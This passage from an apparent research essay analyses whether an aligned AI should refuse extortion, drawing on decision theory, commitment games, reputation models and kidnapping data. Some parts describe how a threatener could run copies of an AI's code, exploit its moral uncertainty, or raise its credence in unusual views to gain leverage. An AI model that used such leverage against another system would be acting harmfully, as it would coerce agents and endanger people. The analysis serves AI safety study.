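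Schwarz admits that neither side can prove its verdict from neutral premises. Which agents do better depends on how one measures success. When a reader pressed him, he granted that purely selfish functional agents often do better than purely selfish causal ones on average across a population. But he would rather judge a theory by its results across a wide range of decision problems, however those problems arose. By that standard the agent that pays does better, because the comparison begins after the blackmail has started.

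*A Critique of Functional Decision Theory* (MacAskill, 2019) gives a more extreme case. An agent must take one of two open boxes. The left one contains a live bomb, and taking it means burning to death. The right one is empty but costs $100. A predictor, now long dead, put the bomb on the left because she expected the agent to go right. Had she expected the agent to go left, she would have put no bomb there. Her predictions are wrong once in a trillion trillion times, and the agent is alone in the universe. An agent that follows functional decision theory takes the left box, bomb included, because agents disposed to go left almost always find no bomb and save $100. MacAskill thinks any plausible theory must recommend the better option to an agent that knows exactly what each option will bring.

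A target that refuses a threatener who is certain to follow through is in much the same position. It can see the harm coming and could avoid it by giving up little, but it still refuses for the sake of a policy that has already failed in this case.

Abram Demski, who works on updateless decision theory, replied in a comment under MacAskill's essay. He would judge a policy by its expected results before the agent sees either box, and by that measure going left is best. He argues that a decision problem should come with an account of how agents get into it, and that any such account of the bomb case includes an overwhelming number of agents who went left and found no bomb.

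MacAskill had already objected to this standard in the essay. He argued that someone who once expected to prefer avocado sandwiches to hummus ones, but has since tasted both and prefers hummus, should obviously choose hummus. Demski answered that "take whichever you turn out to like" is itself a policy, and the one that scores best in advance. This seems right, and it matters for threats because an updateless target can still act on what it learns. It could have a policy of giving in to an actor that would have run its terrible simulations anyway, and of refusing one that would run them only to make the target give in.

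Another reply, which a reader pointed out to Schwarz, is that the person facing the blackmailer may be only a hypothetical version of the victim, whose answer determines whether the real blackmail happens. Schwarz says he is sure that he is real and that nothing he could do would make him hypothetical. That is hard to dispute for a human, but an AI would have more reason to wonder whether it was the real victim, since a threatener with a copy of its code could run the copy, show it a threat and watch what it did.

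*Reframing LessWrong-style decision theory as commitment* (2026) tries to get around the deadlock by not contesting the word "rational". (LessWrong is a web forum where people developed much of this theory.) In its example, a predictor demands $100 to keep an embarrassing fact secret, and wouldn't have bothered without expecting payment. Everyone agrees that it would be good to commit in advance to not paying. The essay therefore recommends making one general commitment, as early as possible, to do whatever it would have been good to commit to in advance. Refusing to pay is then like keeping a promise to one's past self, even when breaking it would now be better. The essay accepts that this commitment also covers the bomb case, and leaves open whether a person could go through with it.

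MacAskill's proposal is similar. He would assess acts and dispositions separately, so paying a blackmailer can be the right act even when a disposition to refuse is the right one to have. This removes much of the dispute for someone building an AI, because the builder chooses its disposition. But neither MacAskill nor Schwarz concedes that the builder should choose functional decision theory. MacAskill expects the best decision procedure to be messier than any of the named theories and to depend on facts about the world and the agent's computing resources. Schwarz points out that an engineer would be wise not to build an agent that follows functional decision theory if someone were set on punishing such agents.

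Defenders of the theory call such cases unfair, since the outcome depends on how the agent decides and not on what it does. Both critics answer that nobody has given a neutral definition of a fair problem. The worry about punishment has some basis in the case of threats, because an actor that profits when targets give in would have a motive to punish agents that refuse, in the hope that builders would stop making such agents.

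Schwarz would prefer to change what the agent wants. A causal agent that is proud or vengeful enough would rather be ruined along with its blackmailer than submit, and blackmailers who know this won't threaten it. Bob's pride would have to be worth more than $9,000 to him, since that is the difference between paying Alice and losing everything. This solution suits an aligned AI less well, because to refuse a threat of enormous suffering, the AI would have to mind giving in even more than it minds the suffering. Its values would then not quite match those of its principals, whereas a policy of refusal could leave its values unchanged.

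Refusing protects Bob only if Alice's decision depends on what he would do. MacAskill observes that a predictor need not run anything like the agent's algorithm, and might know only that Scots tend to choose one way and the English another. If Alice threatens Bob because most people in his town pay, his own policy doesn't affect her forecast. A functional agent would then treat the link between his choice and her forecast as a correlation and pay, as a causal agent would.

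MacAskill also doubts that there is any fact about whether two physical processes run the same algorithm. He imagines a foreign calculator that shows a minus sign where ours shows none, and none where ours shows one. It may compute something different, or its makers may just use the minus sign to mark positive numbers. An AI could avoid part of the problem by letting others read and run its code, which would give a threatener better evidence than the habits of AIs in general. But if the AI can make itself readable, a threatener may be able to do the same.

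### When the threatener has a policy too

If Alice and Bob can each predict the other, Alice may leave Bob alone because he will refuse, or Bob may give in because she has bound herself to press the button if he refuses. Bob's policy does him no harm in the first case because no threat comes, and Alice never has to press the button in the second because he gives in. Both outcomes are equilibria, meaning that neither side could do better by changing its own policy while the other's stayed the same. We therefore can't tell which will happen just by assuming that Alice and Bob are rational and well informed.

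Harrenstein, Brandt and Fischer (2007) make the point about order precise in *Commitment and Extortion*. They study conditional commitments, in which a player binds himself to a particular response to each move the other might make. To apply their method to Alice and Bob, we can lay out the encounter as a table of final holdings.

| | Alice does nothing | Alice presses the button |
|---|---|---|
| Bob keeps his money | Alice $10,000, Bob $10,000 | Alice $9,500, Bob $0 |
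| Bob pays $1,000 | Alice $11,000, Bob $9,000 | Alice $10,500, Bob $0 |

The player who commits first picks the outcome she likes best and promises to do her part in it. For every other move the opponent could make, she threatens whichever response would hurt him most. If disobeying would leave him no better off than obeying, the commitment works. Otherwise she tries again with her next-best outcome.

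If Alice commits first, she aims for the $11,000 she has when Bob pays and she does nothing. She therefore commits to pressing the button, the worst she can do to him, if he keeps his money. Bob would have $9,000 if he paid and nothing if he refused, so he pays. If Bob commits first, he aims to keep his $10,000. If Alice presses the button, the worst he can do to her is still refuse to pay, which leaves her with $9,500. She prefers the $10,000 she already has, so Bob's best commitment is never to pay, and Alice does nothing.

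The payoffs and procedure are the same in both cases, and only the order of commitment differs. Harrenstein and colleagues assume that circumstances fix this order and that nobody can break a commitment. They also find that, in games generally, committing earlier isn't always an advantage. If two players commit at the same moment, their commitments can contradict each other. For example, if one promises to match the other's move and the other promises to make the opposite move, no pair of moves satisfies both promises.

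Other formal work suggests that the ability to commit does little by itself to determine the outcome. *A Commitment Folk Theorem* (2007) concerns games between two players who can choose among suitable commitment devices. In these games, every feasible result that gives each player at least what he could guarantee himself is an equilibrium of some kind. Alice can always keep her $10,000 by doing nothing, while Bob can't guarantee himself anything, because she could press the button whatever he did. The condition is therefore met if he pays, if she leaves him alone, and in many compromises between the two. In *Bilateral Commitment*, Bade, Haeringer and Renou (2006) let both players restrict their own choices but not sign binding agreements. The results they can reach this way are generically inefficient, meaning that some other result would usually have been better for at least one player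 and worse for neither.

Players who can read each other's source code can achieve cooperation in the Prisoner's Dilemma, but no similar solution is known for extortion. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, each player gains by betraying the other, but both do better if they both cooperate than if they both betray. Each can submit a program that cooperates only with an exact copy of itself. Extortion may be different because two prisoners can agree on mutual cooperation as a reasonable outcome, whereas Alice and Bob have different roles and want different outcomes.

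In practice, Alice's and Bob's programs also can't each start by running the other to see what it will do, because neither would ever finish. At some point one program has to stop predicting and act, which gives the other something fixed to respond to.

Making stronger commitments doesn't settle who gives way, because each new commitment has the same form as the last. If Bob binds himself never to pay, Alice can bind herself to threaten and punish even people who have done so. Bob could resolve to ignore commitments of that kind, and Alice could resolve to ignore his resolution. The outcome depends on whose commitment the other side takes as given. Baumann notes that an updateless agent might choose to ignore any evidence that makes a threat more credible, so Bob would not have to adapt to Alice's commitment. But if Alice is also updateless, she could ignore the evidence of Bob's resolve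 in the same way, and press the button when he refuses.

Alice and Bob are not in quite the same position, because Alice can walk away before she commits and keep everything she has. She therefore gains from committing to press the button only if she expects more than a third of people like Bob to give in. A low rate of giving in does not protect targets from a threatener that committed before finding out what they were like.

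Being good at prediction may even be a disadvantage. *Factors of extortion scenarios* reports an argument that the worse predictor gains because he in effect commits first. Suppose Alice is an advanced AI that can predict people perfectly but whose workings nobody can inspect, and Bob is an ordinary person. If Bob resolves never to pay, Alice knows it and has to plan around it. But if Alice commits to carrying out her threat, Bob can't verify it, so her commitment can't influence him.

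The argument assumes that Bob can bind himself and that Alice responds to each forecast by doing whatever is best for her then. If she instead had a policy of threatening people regardless of her forecasts, predicting that Bob would refuse would not stop her. An updateless agent might refrain from extortion if it thought that others reason as it does and that it had been as likely to end up a target as a threatener. Still, the argument suggests that an aligned AI should make its refusals easy to verify and be careful about how closely it studies a threatener's commitments.

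### Giving in sometimes

Yudkowsky illustrates a policy of sometimes giving in with a version of the ultimatum game. Two people can share $10 if they agree on a split, and otherwise both get nothing. You think $5 each is fair, but the other player demands $6 and says he will accept nothing less. Yudkowsky's policy is to accept with a probability slightly below 5/6. The other player then gets just under $5 on average, so he gains nothing by demanding more than a fair share. You get about $3.33 on average, whereas always refusing would leave you with nothing. If he demanded $9, you would accept with a probability just under 5/9. People dispute whether this policy would also remove the incentive to commit first.

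The same idea works for threats, except that the fair amount for Alice to gain from threatening Bob is nothing. Bob must give in rarely enough that she does no better than by leaving him alone. If q is 1, he must give in with a probability just under one in three. At 33%, Alice on average collects $330 and spends $335 on pressing the button, so the threat loses her an average of $5.

If Alice can choose what to demand, Bob's probability of giving in has to fall as the demand rises. Otherwise she could ask for more until the threat paid. The table assumes she always presses the button after a refusal, at a cost of $500.

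| Alice's demand | Bob gives in with a chance just under | Bob's average loss if she threatens anyway |
|---|---|---|
| $250 | 67% | $3,500 |
| $1,000 | 33% | $7,000 |
| $4,500 | 10% | $9,450 |
| $9,500 | 5% | $9,975 |

Always refusing would cost Bob $10,000 in every row. Giving in at random therefore helps him a lot when the demand is small and hardly at all when it is large.

To set his probability of giving in, Bob needs to know something about Alice's costs and how likely she is to follow through. If she has only an even chance of pressing the button after a refusal, his limit for a $1,000 demand drops from 33% to 20%. The 10% lottery described earlier lowers the limit to about 5%. It is safest for Bob to use the lowest limit that fits what he knows. If he knows nothing about her payoffs, he should always refuse.

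The method also fails against someone who would gain by carrying out the "threat". A bank recovers money by repossessing a house after missed mortgage payments, so it has reason to do so even if it is certain the borrower will refuse to pay. A borrower who treated the bank's letters as extortion and refused would lose the house.

Bob also has to stick to the result of his random draw. If it tells him to refuse, then like Schwarz's victim, he can afford to pay but his policy forbids it. He should also draw only once for each threatener. If Alice could delay carrying out her threat and repeat her demand, and Bob gave in with a 33% chance each time, she would have about a 70% chance of payment within three attempts. Alice also has to be able to confirm the probability. She can't do that from one response, but she might from a long record of responses or from the code that makes the draw.

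For threats of suffering, the random policy may be very close to always refusing. In the earlier example of a $100,000 demand backed by $500 of computing, the AI must give in less than 0.5% of the time. Even when Alice demands $1,000, Bob refuses about two out of every three threats she still makes. If she always follows through, each refusal leads to the harm he wanted to prevent, so the policy's results depend heavily on how often threateners misjudge their targets.

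## Allowing for uncertainty about who is committed

How often threateners misjudge Bob depends on what they can learn about him before they act. His refusal deters Alice only if she believes in it, though she doesn't have to be certain. Her threat pays if the chance that he gives in is above qc/(g + qc), which means that it pays as long as her credence in a refusal is below

g / (g + qc)

When q is 1, this is 1,000/1,500, or two thirds. So Alice threatens Bob if she is 60% sure that he will refuse, but not if she is 70% sure.

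Suppose that half the people in Bob's position have bound themselves never to pay and the other half would pay. Alice can't tell for herself which kind Bob is, but a notice on his door says which, and such notices are right 80% of the time for both kinds. If the notice says that he never pays, Bayes' rule raises her credence that he is bound from 50% to 80%, and the threat is no longer worth making. If notices are right only 60% of the time, her credence rises only to 60%, and she threatens him anyway. Notices must be more reliable to deter her when fewer people have bound themselves. If only one person in ten has, they have to be right about 95% of the time.

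A notice that is 80% reliable deters Alice, but Bob still does worse by binding himself to refuse than by staying willing to pay. If he has bound himself, one time in five the notice wrongly marks him as someone who pays. Alice then threatens him, he refuses and he loses everything, so binding himself costs him $2,000 on average. If he had stayed willing to pay, she would have threatened him four times in five, at an average cost of $800. Binding himself is better for him only if notices are right more than ten times in eleven, or about 91% of the time. If they are right between 67% and 91% of the time, a notice that Bob will refuse deters Alice, but binding himself is not worthwhile for him.

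### Commitments that others see imperfectly

If Bob can work out that binding himself is a losing bet, Alice has less reason to believe that half the people like him have done it. Bagwell (1995) applied this kind of reasoning in *Commitment and observability in games* and found that even slight noise in how the second player observes the first player's choice eliminates the advantage of moving first.

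Suppose that Bob can pay a friend $50 to hold his money on terms that forbid any payment under threat. Alice receives a report on whether he has signed, and the report is wrong 1% of the time. If she is sure that he signs, she will dismiss any report that he hasn't as an error and never threaten him. But then Bob can save $50 by not signing, since nothing he does affects her, so she can't be right to be sure that he signs. If she is sure that he doesn't sign, she will dismiss any report that he has and always threaten him. He is then right not to sign, because the contract would only stop him from paying. The only stable outcome in which each of them makes a definite choice is therefore that Bob doesn't sign and Alice threatens him. He loses $1,000, even though the reports are 99% accurate.

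If signing were free instead of costing $50, Bob would have no reason to leave the contract unsigned, and the outcome in which he signs and Alice leaves him alone would barely remain stable. An AI might lose nothing by adopting a policy of refusal, but it would still lose out whenever it mistook a good offer for a threat and refused it.

Bagwell's conclusion depends on ruling out random choices. *Games with Imperfectly Observable Commitment* (van Damme and Hurkens, 1997) shows that if random choices are allowed and the noise is small, there is also an equilibrium close to the outcome under perfect observation. In this equilibrium, Bob signs about 199 times in 200. Alice never threatens him after a report that he has signed, and threatens him about 6% of the time after a report that he hasn't. His average loss is about $56, most of which is the fee. *Imperfectly Observable Commitments in n-Player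 Games* (Güth, Kirchsteiger and Ritzberger, 1996) reaches a similar conclusion for larger groups. Barring special coincidences in the payoffs, at least one outcome of the game without noise approximately survives when the noise is small.

Theory alone doesn't determine which equilibrium people would reach, so Huck and Müller (1998), in *Perfect versus imperfect observability*, had students in Berlin play a game of this kind for money. The first player could commit to a move that earned him 4.80 marks if the other went along, compared with 3.20 in the outcome that Bagwell predicts. With 1% noise, 13 of the 20 first movers committed in the opening round and 19 did so by the fifth. With 10% noise the number rose from 7 to 14, and in a separate session of ten rounds, 9 of 11 committed in each of the last three. Second movers mostly treated the signal as accurate, and first movers learned to rely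 on this. The stakes were a few marks and nobody made threats, so I wouldn't rely too heavily on the result when the second mover is a calculating AI.

Hörtnagl and Kerschbamer (2014), in *How the Value of Information Shapes the Value of Commitment*, give a more general reason to doubt that commitment is so fragile. Bagwell's argument requires the second player to be certain what the first has done. If Alice is even slightly unsure about Bob's preferences or his rationality, she can learn something from the report, so she has a reason to read it. Some people do refuse out of pride. But this only makes it possible for commitment to be valuable, and Bob can still lose by committing, as the 80% notice showed.

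Alice may also not bother to look. *The Fragility of Commitment* finds that in many standard games, if the second player must give up even a little payoff to observe the first player's move, the effect is the same as if the move were unobservable, though commitment regains its value if the players are not perfectly rational. An AI that wants its refusals to deter anyone should therefore make its policy effortless to read, and perhaps send the evidence to likely threateners unasked.

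Inspection carries its own risk for an AI. In *Commitment Games with Conditional Information Disclosure*, Di Giovanni and Clifton (2023) give the example of two countries on the verge of war. One could prove its strength by letting in inspectors, but the inspectors would also discover its weak point. It keeps them out, the other country underestimates it, and the two fight. Similarly, an AI that published its code to prove that it refuses threats might reveal what would hurt it most. Di Giovanni and Clifton propose programs that disclose private information only to programs that disclose theirs in return and follow an agreed plan. They say that current systems can't do this. Even if future ones could, the paper's theorem, like *A Commitment Folk Theorem*, doesn't settle whether Alice leaves Bob alone or gets paid, so this kind of disclosure could prevent executed threats without preventing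 extortion.

### Earning a reputation for refusing

Threateners may also judge Bob by how he responded to earlier threats. Suppose he faces a long series of threateners, receives a new $10,000 before each one, and each knows how he treated the others before them. The economist Reinhard Selten showed that if everyone is rational and fully informed, it is hard to justify refusing early threateners to deter later ones, even though this seems the obvious thing to do. Bob will pay the last threatener, because there is nobody left to deter. The second-to-last threatener knows that a refusal couldn't change what happens in the final round, so he expects payment too. The same reasoning applies to each earlier round, so Bob pays everyone. Selten's example was a chain store that faces a new competitor in each town, and economists call the result the chain-store paradox.

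A tiny doubt is enough to overturn that result. Kreps and Wilson (1982), in *Reputation and Imperfect Information*, suppose competitors think there is a small chance that the store enjoys fighting them. An ordinary store then has a reason to imitate one that enjoys fighting, because failing to fight even once would reveal that it is ordinary. In their example, a competitor enters only if the chance of a fight is below one half. If competitors think there is one chance in a thousand that the store likes fighting, none enters while more than ten towns remain.

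The same logic limits how many threats Bob would have to refuse if he never pays. Nobody threatens him unless they think the chance of refusal is below two thirds, so each refusal multiplies the probability that he never pays by at least 1.5. If that probability starts at one in a thousand, it passes two thirds after at most 17 refusals, whether there are twenty threateners or a million. *Predation, Reputation, and Entry Deterrence* (Milgrom and Roberts, 1982) derives a similar limit for a firm that always fights entrants. In the paper's example, the firm faces at most 4 entries if rivals initially put the chance of such a firm at about one in a thousand, and at most 14 if they put it at one in a billion.

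But a reputation may cost Bob more than it saves him. Refusing costs him $9,000 more than paying, and each later threat he deters saves him only $1,000, so a refusal saves him money overall only if it deters more than nine threats. Seventeen refusals would have to deter more than 153. Kreps and Wilson mostly study stores for which keeping out one competitor is worth more than a fight costs, although they say the basic pattern also holds in the opposite case if enough rounds remain. When the threatened suffering is a million times worse than the concession, a refusal would have to deter more than about a million later threats of the same size. Milgrom and Roberts find that a reputation is worth more the more often its owner can use it, so it would be worth less to an AI that expects one enormous threat.

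In Kreps and Wilson's model, a store that gives in once proves that it is weak, and every later competitor enters. This is a problem for the policy of giving in with some fixed probability. Unless threateners can check the random draw, they can't tell whether Bob gave in because the draw required it or because he lost his nerve.

The threatener may also have a reputation to protect. When Kreps and Wilson make both sides uncertain about each other, the result is a game of chicken. In each round, a weak player gives in with a small probability and otherwise holds out, hoping the other will give in first. Both lose money while this goes on. If each round causes suffering instead, a great deal of it could occur before two agents discover that both would rather have backed down.

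All of this assumes that some targets simply are refusers. Adolph and Wolfstetter (1996), in *Reputation and Imperfectly Observable Commitment*, ask what happens if the tough store is an ordinary store that has chosen to commit itself, and competitors see its commitment imperfectly. A weak store would announce the same plan, so the announcement reveals nothing. In the last town where the tough store plans to fight, competitors have learned nothing that would keep them out, and a fight would deter nobody afterwards, so the store would be better off not fighting there. The same reasoning then applies to the town before, and so on, until competitors enter everywhere, nobody fights them, and Selten's paradox returns. Adolph and Wolfstetter exclude randomised commitments, which rescued Bob from Bagwell's argument, and concede that allowing them might produce other outcomes.

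The difference matters for how to build an AI that refuses threats. If threateners think the AI refuses by nature, as a stubborn person would, a little doubt helps it. If they think its makers adopted the policy as a calculated bluff, they will question whether the makers really went through with it.

### Threats that may misfire and commitments that may fail

Alice can also make what Schelling called a threat that leaves something to chance, for example by connecting her button to a die. With q at one in six, the credence needed to deter her rises from 67% to 92%, so a notice that raises her credence to 80% no longer protects Bob. But each refusal does him only a sixth as much harm on average.

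Bob's own commitment could also fail. Schelling (1956), in *An Essay on Bargaining*, described adversaries who watch and interpret each other's behaviour, each aware that the other is doing the same. In 1982 the economist Vincent Crawford modelled bargainers who try to commit to a demand without knowing whether it will work. Each learns only afterwards how much it would lose by backing down. Trying is tempting because the other side may turn out to be able to give way. If both sides try and both find they would lose too much by backing down, they reach a deadlock that neither wanted.

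Suppose that Alice's commitment to press the button and Bob's commitment not to pay each have a 60% chance of holding. If hers fails, she drops the threat after a refusal, and if his fails, he pays. She then has a 40% chance of collecting $1,000 and a 36% chance of pressing the button. She gains $220 on average, so she goes ahead. The button can therefore be pressed even though both know the odds and neither has misjudged anything. If each also commits without knowing what the other has done, Bob's attempt to commit can't discourage Alice's.

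### Which threateners refusal can stop

Refusal works best against a threatener that wants resources, correctly predicts how the target will respond, and can still back out. It sees that the target won't give in and doesn't make the threat, so the target loses nothing and nobody suffers. A target that gave in to the same threatener would lose d every time.

A threatener with the same aims that wrongly expects the target to give in will make the threat. By then the target's resolve can't deter it, and strengthening that resolve wouldn't correct the mistake. Clearer evidence of the target's resolve beforehand might have prevented it. If the target refuses, a threatener that hasn't committed to carrying out the threat may still drop it, because going ahead would leave the threatener worse off.

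Evidence can't change what a threatener does once it is committed. For example, a program might send a demand to every AI it can find and create suffering whenever one doesn't pay. An AI that receives the demand can prevent the suffering only by paying. Its policy could have mattered earlier, if the programmer estimated how many AIs would refuse before writing the program. One person's policy would hardly change that estimate, but if thousands of copies of the same AI were in use, their shared policy might largely determine it.

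Some threateners want the harm for its own sake, which makes c negative. Threatening is then worthwhile even if the target is certain to refuse, much as some competitors in Kreps and Wilson's second model enter even when sure of a fight. Payment is wasted if such an actor would cause the suffering anyway, but if it would really take the money instead, paying it is a trade that prevents suffering. However, an AI known to pay genuine sadists gives everyone else a reason to pose as one. The AI would need evidence that is hard to fake, for example that the actor had been causing this kind of harm where nobody willing to pay could have known about it.

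### How many threats refusal has to prevent

An AI's designer has to choose a policy without knowing which of these threateners it will meet. Let N₁ be the number of threats the AI would face if it always gave in, and N₂ the number it would face if it always refused. Giving in costs N₁ × d in total, and refusing costs N₂ × q × h. Refusing is therefore the less harmful policy if

N₂ / N₁ < d / (qh)

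For Bob, with q = 1, the right-hand side is one in ten. Suppose a hundred people would threaten him if he always paid. If he always refuses, 94 of them stay away, but six still threaten him because they have misread him, have already committed themselves, or want to hurt him. Refusing then costs him $60,000 in total, while always paying would cost $100,000. If twelve still threatened him, refusing would cost $120,000, so he should pay.

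If the harm is a million times as large as the concession, refusal has to prevent all but one threat in a million. I doubt anyone could show that a policy meets this standard. Kidnapping and ransomware offer some evidence of how threateners respond to refusal, but no record of human crime could confirm a rate that low. A single committed or mistaken threatener among ten thousand would make refusal the worse policy.

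This doesn't mean an AI should give in, because the formula holds d fixed, and a target known to give in would attract bigger demands. If people asked Bob for $9,000 each time, refusing would be worthwhile if it prevented more than one threat in ten. Bigger demands strengthen the case for refusing less when the threat is extreme suffering. If the AI considers losing everything it owns far less bad than that suffering, the ratio stays tiny however much the threatener asks for.

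Giving in also raises N₁, because others hear about it and the payments finance more threats. If a policy of paying drew a million threats and a policy of refusing drew one, the two policies would be about equally bad even at a million to one.

The threatener may also create the suffering after being paid. If s is again the chance of this, giving in costs d + sh per threat, and the condition becomes

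N₂ / N₁ < (d + sh) / (qh)

With the harm at a million times the concession, q at 1 and s at 1%, refusal has to prevent all but about one threat in a hundred, rather than all but one in a million. The answer is extremely sensitive to s, which nobody knows. It also depends on what the designer is trying to minimise. A designer who cared only about suffering would leave out d and compare N₂/N₁ with s/q. If threateners always kept their word, s would be zero, and refusal could do better than conceding by this measure only by keeping resources away from actors that would use them to cause suffering later.

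A lower q makes refusal easier to justify. With Alice's die, refusal is better for Bob if it prevents more than 40% of the threats, and with the 10% lottery it is better if it prevents any. A threatener that reduces its own expected losses by lowering q also loses some leverage over the target.

### When the target is unsure what it values

So far, the target has known the value of h. But an aligned AI may be unsure what its principals value, or what they would value after more thought, and a threatener can exploit this. Suppose someone threatens to create suffering minds. On one moral view, nothing can make up for extreme suffering, and creating these minds would count as a loss of $1,000,000. On another, enough happy minds would make up for it, and the AI could create them for $2,000. An AI certain of the second view would never pay more than $2,000. If it instead gives the first view 10%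 credence and the second 90%, and weighs the views accordingly, h is $101,800.

The threatener can also choose what to threaten. It only has to find which of the things the AI's principals might care about is easiest to violate, without knowing whether they do care about it. An AI that gave a credence of 1% to each of twenty unusual moral views would give the threatener twenty things to threaten. If one of those views implied a loss of $1,000,000, h would still be $10,000, as much harm as Alice can do to Bob. A threatener might also try to make the AI take such a view more seriously before making its demand.

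Better knowledge of human values would remove some of these targets. Training the AI to ignore views it considers unlikely would remove them too, but if one of those views were correct, the AI would be indifferent to real suffering, including suffering that nobody was using as a threat.

Uncertainty about values also makes a refusal harder to believe. A threatener might read an AI's code and find a firm policy of refusing threats, but suspect that the AI would make an exception for something it had never considered. With g at $100,000 and c at $500, even a 1% chance of such an exception would make the threat worthwhile.

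## Checking refusal against evidence from kidnapping and ransomware

Refusing threats does less harm than giving in only if it prevents enough of them, and we can't work out that number from theory. Nobody has data on threats against AI systems. Kidnapping is probably the closest crime with a long record, because the kidnapper threatens a harm that would gain him nothing, and he often faces a government that has said in advance that it won't pay.

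### Selten's kidnapper

Reinhard Selten, who devised the chain-store paradox, also modelled kidnapping as a game between a kidnapper and the hostage's family in *A simple game model of kidnapping* (1976). Iqbal, Masson and Abbott (2017) restate and extend the model in *Kidnapping model*. In Selten's game, the kidnapper first decides whether to take a hostage. If he does, he demands a ransom D, and the family offers an amount C between nothing and D. He then either releases the hostage for C or kills the hostage. Finally, the police catch him with probability k. If he is caught after releasing the hostage, the family gets its money back.

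A calculating kidnapper never kills in this model, since killing forfeits the ransom and earns him no lighter punishment. If that were all, the family would offer nothing. Selten therefore supposes that a low offer may enrage the kidnapper into killing, with probability

a × (1 − C/D)

where a is a number between 0 and 1. A full payment makes the hostage safe, and an offer of nothing brings death with probability a. So a corresponds to q in the earlier calculations, and the family's loss if the hostage dies corresponds to h.

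To minimise its expected loss, the family pays in full any demand up to ah / [(1 + a)(1 − k)]. Above that, it offers only part of the demand, and it offers less as the kidnapper demands more. Once the demand passes ah / [(1 − a)(1 − k)], it offers nothing. The kidnapper's best demand is the largest one the family will pay in full.

Suppose there are no police, and Alice would press her button with 10% probability if Bob offered nothing. Her best demand is $909. If she asked for $1,000, Bob would offer $500 and accept a 5% risk of losing everything, which costs him $975 on average. If she asked for more than $1,111, he would offer nothing.

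Kidnapping is worthwhile if ah/(1 + a) is greater than kX, where X is what the kidnapper loses by being caught. Better policing therefore deters kidnappers, but it can also raise the ransom a victim's family will pay, because they may get the money back. If the police have an even chance of catching Alice and recovering the money, Bob will pay up to $1,818. Iqbal and colleagues add that releasing the hostage may stop being the kidnapper's best choice if the police try harder to catch kidnappers who release hostages than those who kill them.

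In Selten's game, the family chooses its offer after the kidnapper has taken the hostage, so an earlier announcement that it will never pay makes no difference. But if something made payment impossible, and the kidnapper knew this and wanted only money, he would not carry out the kidnapping. Most real policies of refusal fall between an empty announcement and a complete bar on payment.

### What concessions do to later kidnappings

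*Why concessions should not be made to terrorist kidnappers* (Brandt, George and Sandler, 2016) makes the best statistical case for refusal. It compares kidnappings of people from three groups of countries: the United States and the United Kingdom, which say they don't pay; the rest of the European Union; and ten countries whose governments reportedly pay, including France, Germany and Italy. The second and third groups overlap. The model estimates how the rate of kidnappings responds to terrorists' earlier successes in negotiation. It also allows for jumps in the underlying rate and infers their dates from the data.

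The governments' behaviour differed less than their reputations would suggest. These are the shares of cases that ended in concessions, as reported by Jenkins (2018), in *Does the U.S. No-Concessions Policy Deter Kidnappings of Americans?*, a review for the RAND Corporation:

| Nationality of hostages | 1978–2000 | 2001–2013 |
|---|---|---|
| United States | 23.1% | 10.7% |
| United Kingdom | 10.9% | 10.4% |
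| Rest of the European Union | 18.8% | 21.1% |
| Ten countries that reportedly pay | 20.2% | 23.8% |

Some of the concessions for American hostages came from other governments. Even so, a kidnapper looking at this record would have seen that two countries made concessions about one time in ten, and others about one time in four.

Brandt and colleagues estimate that between 2001 and 2013 the terrorists' successes encouraged 64% to 87% more kidnappings, depending on the group of countries. From 1978 to 2013 the figure was 26% to 57%. They conclude that by holding to their policy of refusal after 2001, the United States and the United Kingdom avoided an 87% rise in the median rate at which terrorists kidnapped their citizens. Even so, they expect terrorists to go on taking American and British hostages out of grievance and for the publicity.

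### Why RAND was not persuaded

Brian Jenkins, who has studied hostage-taking since 1972, doubts that the American policy of refusing concessions does much to deter it. The policy grew, almost by accident, from President Nixon's answer to a reporter's question. In March 1973 Black September seized diplomats in Khartoum and demanded, among other things, the release of Robert Kennedy's assassin. When the reporter asked about the demand, Nixon said the government would not give in to blackmail. The terrorists heard the broadcast and murdered two Americans and a Belgian within hours.

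Terrorists and other kidnappers seized 356 Americans between 1970 and 2016, more than any other nationality in Jenkins's comparison, which uses a University of Maryland database. The United Kingdom, the other country that refuses, came second with 149. France had 143 and Germany 108. The American totals by decade, starting with the 1970s, were 78, 66, 118 and 48, and they show no visible break after 1973. Jenkins warns that the numbers are too small for confident conclusions, and that Americans may simply be easier to find abroad.

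He gives three reasons why the policy might fail: kidnappers may not know about it, may not believe it or may not care. Disbelief would be understandable, because the US government refuses to pay terrorists but lets families and companies pay, lets other governments make concessions for American hostages, and exchanges prisoners with enemies in wartime. In the 1980s the Reagan administration also secretly sold arms to Iran to get hostages out of Lebanon. Individual hostages came home, but the kidnappers took more people and so still had hostages to trade. A foreign kidnapper could reasonably conclude from this record that somebody usually pays for Americans.

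A kidnapper who isn't after a ransom has little reason to care about a policy of refusal. Terrorists also take hostages for publicity, to shield themselves from bombing, or to embarrass a government. Some make demands they expect a government to reject, so that they can kill the hostage and blame the government.

Jenkins finds better evidence that giving in encourages kidnapping than that refusing deters it. In September 1969 Brazil freed 15 prisoners in exchange for the American ambassador. The following June it freed 40 for the German ambassador, and after guerrillas took the Swiss ambassador in December, it freed 70. In Argentina the government took a hard line, so the guerrillas turned to companies, whose ransoms rose from tens of thousands of dollars to tens of millions. Uruguay refused to make concessions, and kidnappings continued there too. Jenkins concludes that the destruction of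 the groups responsible had the most powerful influence on kidnapping in all three countries, though he does not endorse the brutal methods the governments used.

### How both could be right

Seth Loertscher and Daniel Milton's 2015 study, as summarised by Jenkins, found that jihadist kidnappings often seemed opportunistic and that nationality did not appear to influence who was taken. A kidnapper who takes any foreigner he comes across can't treat each nationality differently, so he responds to the average chance of payment among the people he might catch. Suppose Alice makes threats when the chance of payment is above one in three. If 40% of the people in Bob's town would pay and she can't tell who they are, she threatens the other 60% as well.

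Concessions by one country would then endanger every country's citizens. Comparing countries wouldn't reveal this effect, because those that paid and those that refused would suffer together. So the lack of a link between a country's policy and its number of hostages suggests that a country gains little protection by refusing alone, but it doesn't show that payment is harmless.

The finding of Brandt and colleagues has its own problems. Governments and families hide payments, so some supposed refusals may have been concessions. Groups that won concessions might also have kidnapped more people anyway because they were growing stronger. Jenkins calls the results robust but wants a closer look at other factors that may have affected them.

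### The price that hostages pay

The evidence is clearer on what happens to hostages whose governments refuse to pay. New America's *To Pay Ransom or Not to Pay Ransom?* (2017) covers 1,185 Westerners whom terrorists, militants and pirates took hostage after 2001. Jihadist groups freed 81% of their hostages from EU countries other than the UK, compared with 33% of their British hostages and 25% of their American ones. In Syria, Islamic State released 14 of its 16 continental European hostages, while all four of its American hostages died.

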